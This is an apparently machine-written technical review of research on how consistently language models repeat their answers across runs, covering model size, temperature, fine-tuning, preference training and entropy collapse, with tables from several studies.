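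They also point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed more runs than GPT-4.1 mini with the detailed prompt, but the share of problems it solved in every run was lower, at 47.5% compared with 50%. This is weak evidence, because 47.5% of 100 problems is not a whole number. With the minimal prompt, the two models had equal pass rates, and GPT-4.1 had the higher share of problems solved in every run.

Strong performance doesn't guarantee consistent results in other tasks either. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) tested several open-weight models three times each on extracting evidence from research papers. Scores varied least for Gemma 4 and the small Qwen 3.5 9B, and most for MiniMax-M2.5. The paper compares overall scores rather than individual answers, so changes in answers that cancelled each other out would not show.

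### Models that repeat their mistakes

Coding agents often fail the same way every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on every one of 50 bug reports from five Python projects, with the same scaffold and a temperature of 0.5. A fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five wrong fixes |
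|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Llama 4 submitted a wrong fix in all five runs for 33 bugs. Claude submitted a correct fix in all five runs for 27 bugs and a wrong fix in all five for another 7, so its result was the same every time for at least 34 bugs. If we count only whether each run passed or failed, the two models may have been about equally consistent, although Claude succeeded more than three times as often.

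Mehta reports that for almost every bug, either all five runs succeeded or none did. This overstates the pattern for GPT-5, which fixed 31 of the 50 bugs at least once but had only 111 successful runs in total. It can have fixed at most 20 bugs in all five runs, so at least 11 had mixed results.

One of the bugs was in Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, which took four lines. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way and also failed every time.

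Mehta tested whether such repetition was typical by comparing the wrong fixes that each model submitted for the same bug. On average, these fixes shared 36% to 67% of their code tokens, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 10% for fixes to different bugs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because two fixes for one bug will touch the same code even if their logic differs. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing hardly improved success rates, which rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude.

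Models can also repeat the same error when a task calls for a single answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three models on selecting genes that met a statistical threshold. The models usually returned the same list each time, but some lists shared no genes with the one from standard statistical software.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in all 15 random samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors. The larger models were therefore more accurate, but a larger share of their remaining errors was self-consistent.

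Different models don't necessarily repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Coding agents overlapped more in the bugs they failed to fix. Based on the overlap Mehta reports, Llama 4 submitted five wrong fixes for about 17 of the 19 bugs where GPT-5 did, though the fixes may have differed.

### Comparing models with similar accuracy

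A researcher can separate consistency from accuracy by comparing a commercial and an open-weight model that are right equally often on the same items. The comparison is most informative when both are right about half the time. At 95% accuracy, even the most inconsistent model would give one right and one wrong answer in only 9.5% of pairs, which leaves little room for the two models to differ.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a design close to this one in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, mainly to study why repeated samples agree on wrong answers. They used records of 50 answers per question in each run for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, and collected 32 answers per run from each of five open-weight models. When a run's most common answer was wrong, they measured how many of the samples gave it.

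The table converts their index back into percentages for models of similar accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy of single answers | Samples giving the most common answer, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 46.9% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 47.4% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 46.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Closed | 49.2% | 77% |
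| Qwen3.5 122B | Open | 49.0% | 67% |

Among models with nearly equal accuracy, there is no consistent gap between the frontier and open-weight groups. Gemma 4 31B repeated its wrong answers more than GPT-4.1 did, and Qwen3.5 122B repeated them less than GPT-4.1 mini did. The comparison is approximate because the figures cover only runs with a wrong majority and nobody recorded the temperature for the GPT-4.1 models.

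Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a fixed preference could explain the repetition. If a model gives one wrong option a 90% probability on a question, its samples will mostly agree even if they are independent. The researchers estimated each model's preferences on a question from its other runs, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the observed agreement. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in the open-weight models. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME mathematics problems.

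Differences in data collection may explain the rest of the gap. The GPT-4.1 records came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so preferences estimated from one person's runs may fit another's poorly. The open-weight models all received a fixed prompt. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling procedure.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* contains two more near matches, both between GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 was steadier in the basic test. The researchers then let each agent retry up to five times within a run, with or without feedback from a simulated user on what had gone wrong.

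| Condition | Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per run | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| One attempt per run | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Retries without feedback | GPT-5 | 64.5% | 55.7% |
| Retries without feedback | Kimi K2.5 | 62.3% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | GPT-5 | 73.0% | 63.2% |
| Retries with feedback | Kimi K2.5 | 72.7% | 63.4% |

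With feedback, the two models had almost the same success rate and the gap in consistency disappeared. Without feedback, their success rates were only 2.2 points apart, but the share of tasks completed in all three runs was still 6.1 points higher for GPT-5. The difference in accuracy therefore seems to explain much of the original 9.7-point gap, but perhaps not all of it. Retries also change what the test measures, since an agent that often fails its first attempt can still look consistent if it recovers.

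Other comparisons of models with similar accuracy also give mixed results. In APIFlow-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash had nearly the same average success rate as Claude Opus 4.8 but repeated its successes less often. In Banerjee and Raichura's coding study, GPT-4o and Llama 405B had similar success rates, but GPT-4o had too few repeated tasks for a useful comparison. None of these studies matched the models on both size and serving setup.

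### Choices with no right answer

Researchers can also remove accuracy as a factor by testing choices that have no right answer. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* tested app recommendations and found a large gap, but most of its open-weight models were small and ran on a workstation.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 680 moral dilemmas without an obvious answer, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Most models divided their choices between the two options. Only seven had clear preferences, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20, and six of those were available only through a company's service. However, the 12 open models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also pooled answers to six wordings of each dilemma, so the splits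 partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made a better comparison with larger open-weight models. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one post, someone had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. Each model could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information.

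The four models judged every post three times at a temperature of 0.4. The researchers also made trivial edits to the posts, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, and checked whether the verdict changed.

| Model | Weights | Verdicts not all the same in three identical runs | Verdict changed after a trivial edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 6.2% | 7.1% |
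| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 13.4% | 8.2% |

Given the same posts, both commercial models repeated their verdicts more consistently than both open-weight models. The four models ranked in the same order in a second test, which used 15 samples for each of 200 posts. Unequal temperatures can't explain this gap, and neither can a difference in accuracy in the usual sense. Skill may still have contributed, because many of the posts probably have a verdict that most readers would accept. Size, training and serving also remain possible causes.

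The gap nearly disappeared after trivial edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits is within the models' normal variation, but the first column counts any disagreement among three identical runs, while the second compares one new verdict with the majority of those three. By the second measure, an identical run would typically differ from the majority about 1.3% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 4.5% for DeepSeek V3. The edits therefore changed more verdicts than repetition alone, and they affected the steadiest model most. People with the same problem rarely describe it in identical words, so GPT-4.1's advantage may be much smaller in practice than when a prompt is repeated exactly.

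## Are larger models steadier?

Large open-weight models have mostly been steadier than small ones, most clearly on easy questions. On hard questions larger models also vary less, but their consistency improves more slowly than their accuracy, so a growing share of their remaining errors changes from run to run. Size alone is a poor predictor of a particular model's consistency, because models of the same size can differ as much as models of very different sizes.

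Open-weight families are the best test of whether larger models are steadier, because their developers publish parameter counts and researchers can run every member with the same settings. Commercial developers mostly keep their models' sizes secret. In APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini were much less steady than the flagships, which is consistent with an effect of size, but outsiders can't tell how much smaller they are or how else they differ.

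### Small and large models from the same family

In *SCORE*, a set of robustness tests, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave nine open-weight models the same questions five times each at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the random seed. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems without answer options. The table shows accuracy and pairwise agreement between runs for three model families.

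| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro agreement | MATH accuracy | MATH agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.7% | 83.3% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 39.0% | 47.2% | 40.1% | 33.7% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 65.8% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.6% | 92.5% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
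| Qwen2 72B | 63.7% | 86.9% | 68.0% | 74.6% |

All the models have open weights and ran on the same server software and type of GPU. Access, settings and serving therefore can't explain much of the difference within a family, but capability still rises with size. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about 20 points of agreement on both tests. Going from 70 to 405 billion added another 8.5 points on MMLU-Pro but only 3 on MATH.

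Qwen2 7B, the smallest of the nine models, was the steadiest on MMLU-Pro. The rank correlation between size and agreement on that benchmark is about 0.3 across all nine models, but about 0.8 without Qwen2 7B.

Qwen2 7B was right less than half the time, so it must have repeated many wrong answers. When Nalbandyan and colleagues varied the prompt's wording, its agreement on MMLU-Pro fell to 49.1%, compared with 72.2% for Qwen2 72B. On MATH, Qwen2 72B was steadier even with a fixed prompt. Perhaps Qwen2 7B usually answered MMLU-Pro questions by choosing a letter with little or no working, which would leave few places for two runs to diverge, while MATH problems required more writing.

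Size seems to affect consistency largely through accuracy. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate on MATH and almost equally consistent, although the Llama model has more than three times as many parameters. But accuracy and size together don't determine consistency. The consistency of Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B differed by almost 10 points, although their MATH accuracy was within a point.

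Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size, but their agreement between runs differed. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 was 9 points more accurate than Llama 3, but its agreement was 5 points lower. On MATH, it was more accurate and its agreement was 16 points higher.

### Ten repetitions at IBM Research

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, found a wider gap between small and large models. This is the published version of the IBM Research study that counts a question as consistent when at least nine of ten answers match. In their tests, models with 2 to 10 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion did much better. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, and MedQA, a test drawn from the US medical licensing exam.

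The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions that each model answered consistently at three temperatures, according to the 2025 version of the study.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5% | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.0% | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
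| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.0% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.6% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The gap in consistency between small and large models grows with temperature. Llama 3 8B Instruct was 19 points behind Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 0.3 and 44 points behind at 1. Two models that look fairly similar at a low temperature may behave very differently at a service's default temperature.

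Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the whole gap in consistency. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral was only 5.5 points more accurate than Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the share of questions it answered consistently was 20 points higher. On 29% of the questions, Mixtral gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten.

The evidence on larger models is thin because Pinhanez and colleagues tested only three. They also warn that larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training, and memorised answers are likely to be steady. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on different machines from the other models. Most answers stopped after three tokens, so the results may not hold for verdicts that follow a long explanation.

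A larger model also isn't always steadier than a smaller one. On MedQA at a temperature of 0.3, IBM's Granite 3.1 Instruct models with 2 and 8 billion parameters both answered 75% of questions consistently, although the larger one was right 43% of the time and the smaller one 30%. Their MMLU-Redux results can't be reliably compared because the row printed for the 2-billion-parameter model is identical at every temperature to the row for another model, Granite 3.2 8B, which is probably a copying error.

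### Base and fine-tuned versions of the same size

Further training can change consistency as much as size does. At a temperature of 0.3, the base version of Llama 3 8B answered 53% of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently, compared with 79% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Granite 3.1 8B, the figures were 63% and 78%. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-trained one would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of size.

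Pinhanez and colleagues also compared four models before and after other developers fine-tuned them on medical text. All eight versions have about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows their MedQA results.

| Starting model | Medical version | Accuracy at 0.7 | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MedLlama3 | 47% → 73% | 72% → 96% | 39% → 89% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Bio-Medical Llama 3 | 57% → 70% | 87% → 88% | 70% → 60% |
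| Mistral 7B Instruct | BioMistral | 31% → 33% | 79% → 75% | 58% → 34% |
| Llama 1 7B | MedAlpaca | 19% → 29% | 20% → 49% | 16% → 19% |

Medical training made every model more accurate at temperature 0.7 but had no consistent effect on steadiness. MedLlama3 was much steadier than its starting model at both temperatures. Bio-Medical Llama 3 gained 13 points of accuracy at 0.7 but lost 10 points of consistency. A hospital that chose it for its higher exam score would get better answers on average, but more of them would change when someone asked the same question again.

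These eight models are all about the same size, but at a temperature of 0.3 they ranged from 20% to 96%. That range is wider than the gap between the small and large models on MMLU-Redux. Llama 1, an old model that was about as accurate as guessing among five options, had the lowest figure.

### Personality questionnaires

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested opinions rather than knowledge in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. Using their framework, PERSIST, they collected over two million responses from 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "Is talkative" or "Worries a lot" described them. The statements came from two psychological questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

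In the main test, each model completed the questionnaires 250 times at temperature zero, with the statements in a different order each time. Earlier statements and ratings stayed in the conversation, so the text before a given statement varied from run to run. In another test, the researchers reworded the statements. PERSIST therefore measures how much a model's answers change when its input changes slightly, rather than whether it gives the same answer to identical input.

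Larger models' ratings of a given statement had lower standard deviations, and the trend was statistically very clear. But even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that rated a single statement 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a pairwise agreement of 82%.

There is less evidence about the very largest models than the headline range suggests. The main comparison of sizes included only one model above 400 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B. The DeepSeek models, which are larger, were included only in a separate test of reasoning.

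Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement with size could come from larger models giving more extreme ratings, rather than from real steadiness. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than typical people, and a model whose average rating is close to 5 has little room to vary.

Large and small models also responded differently to changes in the test. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models with at least 50 billion parameters steadier and smaller ones much less steady. Rewording the statements made the large models more variable but had no clear effect on the small ones. The large group had only four models, so these differences could depend on which models were chosen.

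Reasoning before each answer generally made ratings more variable. This happened in the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, and in two Claude models that the researchers added for this test. GPT-OSS lets users choose how much the model reasons, and its ratings varied more when it reasoned more. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6, since reasoning models perform poorly at zero, and again shuffled the statements.

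In the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, most models also assigned higher probabilities to their ratings after reasoning, even as the ratings varied more. For example, a model's reasoning might support "agree" in half its runs and "neutral" in the other half, and its rating might almost always match that reasoning. Each rating would then have a probability near 100%, but the ratings would be evenly split. An operator who used that probability to find unstable decisions would miss this one.

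### Small models that repeated every output

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They tested five models on financial tasks at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed. The models answered questions about banks' annual reports, wrote database queries in SQL, and summarised information for clients. The table shows how often the outputs were identical.

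| Model | Questions on reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco recommend models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and class GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant. Each percentage rests on only 16 runs, so 12.5% means two outputs. The 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36% for that figure and extends down to 80.6% for a perfect score. The difference between the smallest models and GPT-OSS-120B is too large to be chance, but the exact figures are unreliable. Raising the temperature to 0.2 increased GPT-OSS-120B's score on database queries to 31%, although more randomness should lower the score.

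The percentages also depend on whole texts matching character for character, so a different word in a summary counted as a failure even if the facts were the same. An auditor who needs to reproduce a document exactly might reasonably want this test. It is a poor measure of whether a decision would change because, as Atil and colleagues found, the text can vary while the answer stays the same.

How the models were served may also have contributed. Qwen2.5 7B ran on a local computer, and the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. Granite's perfect score shows that the cloud service could repeat outputs exactly, but the service may have handled a much larger model differently. Khatchadourian and Franco blame the architecture of large models in one passage and batching in another, and their experiment can't separate the two. Thinking Machines Lab eliminated such variation in a larger model by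 changing only the server's kernels, so a large model need not be unstable at temperature zero.

GPT-OSS-120B differs from the two small models in more than size. It reasons before answering, which makes its text more vulnerable to server noise. It also uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for any one token, so by that count it is smaller than either small model. The other large models repeated every database query, so without GPT-OSS-120B, the evidence that larger models are less steady comes almost entirely from the questions on annual reports.

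A follow-up, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), compared decisions instead of whole texts. Agents investigated invented compliance alerts and data problems. For an alert, the agent could check a sanctions list, a customer profile and a risk score before deciding whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. The table shows the share of cases in which every run ended in the same decision.

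| Model | Runs per case | Compliance alerts | Data problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 64% |

The smallest model was again the steadiest on alerts, and it shared first place on data problems. The commercial models had an advantage because they had fewer runs. By Khatchadourian's calculation, a case with a true split of 90 to 10 would look unanimous 73% of the time with three runs and 43% with eight. The Claude models were also probably at a disadvantage, because the software never sent them a temperature, so they ran at Anthropic's default.

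Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B are easier to compare, because both ran locally at temperature zero with the same seed and number of runs. The smaller model was steadier by 14 points on alerts and 10 on data problems. However, the two models come from different families, and all the results share a possible flaw. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an output, it defaulted to "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data problems. A model that repeatedly failed to give a valid decision would therefore have looked perfectly steady.

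### Easy and hard questions

Consistency depends on how hard the question is. In the SCORE tests, answers to the easiest level of MATH problems were identical across all five seeds 85% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the hardest level. An average over a whole test can therefore hide differences in how model size affects consistency on easy and hard questions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

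error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, such as a preference for one wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPQA, a harder science test. Each model answered every question 30 times at a temperature of 0.6, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. The variance therefore comes from both the change of examples and random sampling. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, to separate easy questions from hard ones.

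On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew, meaning that larger models repeated a larger share of their errors. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding about self-consistent errors in larger models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions.

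A rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model flips more often. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right with probability p. With a squared-error measure, one of those the researchers used,

bias² = 2(1 − p)² and variance = 2p(1 − p)

The total error is 2(1 − p), so the share that comes from variance is p. If a small model is right 50% of the time on a question, half of its error is variance and two of its runs agree 50% of the time. If a larger model is right 80% of the time, 80% of its error is variance, but two of its runs agree 68% of the time. The larger model is steadier, but it is also more "incoherent" because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance.

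On hard questions, larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster than variance. Larger models in a family therefore tend to repeat their answers more consistently on both easy and hard questions, though the gain is smaller on hard ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* is not evidence that larger models are less consistent in this sense.

Its other evidence on size has little bearing on flips. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Variance again fell more slowly than bias as size increased. But these models ran at temperature zero from many starting points, so the variance was between different inputs.

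Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. This also held for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, so it isn't limited to open-weight models.

A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whereas more reasoning made ratings less stable in PERSIST. One plausible explanation is that GPQA questions, unlike those in a personality questionnaire, have a right answer on which different lines of reasoning can converge.

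Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An operator can therefore gain a good deal by paying for repeated answers on hard questions, where more of a large model's error is variance. The gain is smaller on easy questions, because a large model makes few errors there and mostly repeats the same ones.

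## Do human feedback and constitutional training make decisions steadier?

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually narrow the range of answers a model gives, which should make many of its decisions steadier. They can also leave a model almost evenly split between answers, or make it repeat a wrong answer more often. Constitutional training changes where the feedback comes from but optimises the model in much the same way, and none of the studies below measures its separate effect on repeat consistency. Developers of open-weight models use these methods too, so post-training can explain a difference in steadiness only if commercial developers do more of it or do it differently.

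### How preference training concentrates choices

RLHF trains a language model to earn a high reward, r, from a model of human preferences (the reward model), with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref stands for the starting model's probabilities, π for the trained model's, and β for the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the known solution to this problem. Rewritten so that a larger β means a stronger penalty, it is

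π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a starting model approves a refund in 60% of runs and denies it in 40%. The reward is 1 higher for approving than for denying, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of approval by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the model now approves the refund in about 92% of runs. The chance that two runs agree rises from 52% to 85%.

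Lowering the starting model's temperature to about 0.17 would have the same effect on this request. But a lower temperature can only strengthen a preference the model already has, whereas training can also reverse it. If training rewarded denial instead, by the same amount, approvals would fall from 60% to 17%.

Training can also make a decision less steady. Suppose the starting model approves in 90% of runs and the reward again favours denial by 1. The trained model then approves in 55% of runs, and pairwise agreement falls from 82% to about 50%, because the reward nearly cancels the original preference for approval but is too weak to establish a preference for denial.

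Under the formula, the 60–40 split stays the same if approving and denying earn the same reward. This could happen with a moral dilemma on which human raters disagree. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that the larger the difference in reward between two answers, the more likely a rater is to prefer the one with the higher reward. If a share s of raters prefers option A, the best-fitting difference between A's reward and the other option's is ln(s / (1 − s)). A language model that starts at 50–50 will then choose A with odds of (s / (1 − s)) to the power 1/β.

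| Raters who prefer A | Model picks A, β = 1 | Model picks A, β = 0.5 | Model picks A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Almost 100% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the model splits its answers in the same proportion as the raters. With a smaller β, it chooses the majority's answer more often than the raters did. It keeps giving both answers to a dilemma only if the raters are almost evenly divided or β is fairly large.

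Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement using CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday choices between two reasonable options. One question asks whether a traveller should schedule a holiday in advance or decide along the way. Each pair of options represents opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 towards one end of a dimension. Simulated raters favoured that end on 100%, 75% or 55% of the training questions, depending on the copy.

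The researchers then measured how often the model gave the favoured option the higher probability on new questions. Before training, the average was 50%, because they trained separate copies towards each end. With the weakest penalty, it rose to 92% for unanimous raters, 93% for a 75% majority and 70% for a 55% majority. The 75% majority had as much effect as unanimous raters because the reward model learned the majority view and applied it to nearly every question. With the 55% majority, the rewards for the two options typically differed by 0.01 or less, compared with 0.08 to 0.50 for unanimous raters.

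This result fits the formula's general prediction, but it doesn't measure repeat consistency, because a question counts the same whether the model gives the favoured option a probability of 51% or 99%. After training with unanimous raters and the weakest penalty, the models also put an average of only 41% of their first-token probability on the two answer letters, and the test left out the other 59%.

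Training can also make a model favour one answer so strongly that instructions no longer change its response. In another experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to imitate answers from only one point of view. Before this training, the model could answer from either point of view on request for 88% of the new questions. Afterwards it could do so for 0.9%, and it gave the favoured answer whichever point of view the prompt requested. The trained model would be very steady but of little use to an operator whose policy differed from the favoured answer.

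The damage was smaller when the model answered in its own words, and it was reversible. After a little extra training in recognising which answer matched each point of view, the model could follow either view on more than 90% of questions, and it mostly kept its trained default.

Dierking and colleagues also propose preserving a mix of views by penalising a model when its answers depart from a chosen mix. They measure the mix across many prompts, because a target for each prompt would require the model to change its stance when someone repeats the same request. A developer could therefore keep a model from always taking one side without making it change its answer when a question is repeated.

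### Equally good answers

Training can still pick a winner among answers that earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simplified model of learning in which

d/dt ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

Here p_A is the probability of answer A, and a_A is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average reward. Suppose a model responds to a complaint with a refund in 50% of runs, a replacement in 30% and no action in 20%. The refund and the replacement each earn a reward of 1, and no action earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the refund and the replacement each exceed it by 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.04. The refund therefore becomes more likely relative to the replacement, although both earn the same reward, because the model already chose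 it more often.

The effect occurs only when some answers earn less reward than others. If every answer earned the same reward, none would exceed the average and their probabilities would stay the same. The effect therefore doesn't apply to a dilemma whose only two options earn the same reward.

The penalty for departing from the starting model works against favoring one of several equally rewarded answers, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps those answers in their original proportions. Some developers train without it. In a simple grid task with four equally good outcomes, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard training method put most of the probability on one of them. The experiment did not involve a language model, but it suggests that training could make a model repeat one decision even when the reward doesn't favor it over the alternatives.

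### Falling entropy during reinforcement learning

Researchers often use entropy to measure how concentrated a model's choices are. Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. A 60–40 split between two options has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 92–8 split has 0.40 bits.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the entropy of the first token of each answer fell steadily as training went on. Tomihari trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning with an existing reward model. The first token depends only on the prompt, so differences later in the text can't affect the comparison.

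Tomihari's explanation is based on how a model represents its input, as a long list of numbers. These lists were fairly similar even for unrelated text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61. When training makes a rewarded token more likely after one prompt, it therefore tends to make that token more likely after other prompts too. Because the model generates its own training answers, the rewarded tokens are mostly ones it was already likely to produce, so its confidence rises generally.

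Tomihari's prompts were open-ended, such as a request to describe two children playing with a ball on a beach. Lower entropy on such a prompt may only mean that more answers begin with the same word, whereas for a one-token verdict it would mean fewer flips.

The same trend appears in much larger models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained ByteDance models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters and found that the entropy of the responses fell continuously during RLHF. They regard this as a problem because it limits how varied and creative the answers can be and may make the model less adaptable to different tasks.

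### Where diversity disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity each stage of post-training removes. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers publish a copy from every stage. Each copy answered prompts from 15 tasks, giving 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

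The comparison covers three training routes. The Think route teaches the model to reason at length by imitating two other models. The Instruct route starts from the Think model after its imitation stage and adds examples from a wider range of sources. Both routes continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

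| Route | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

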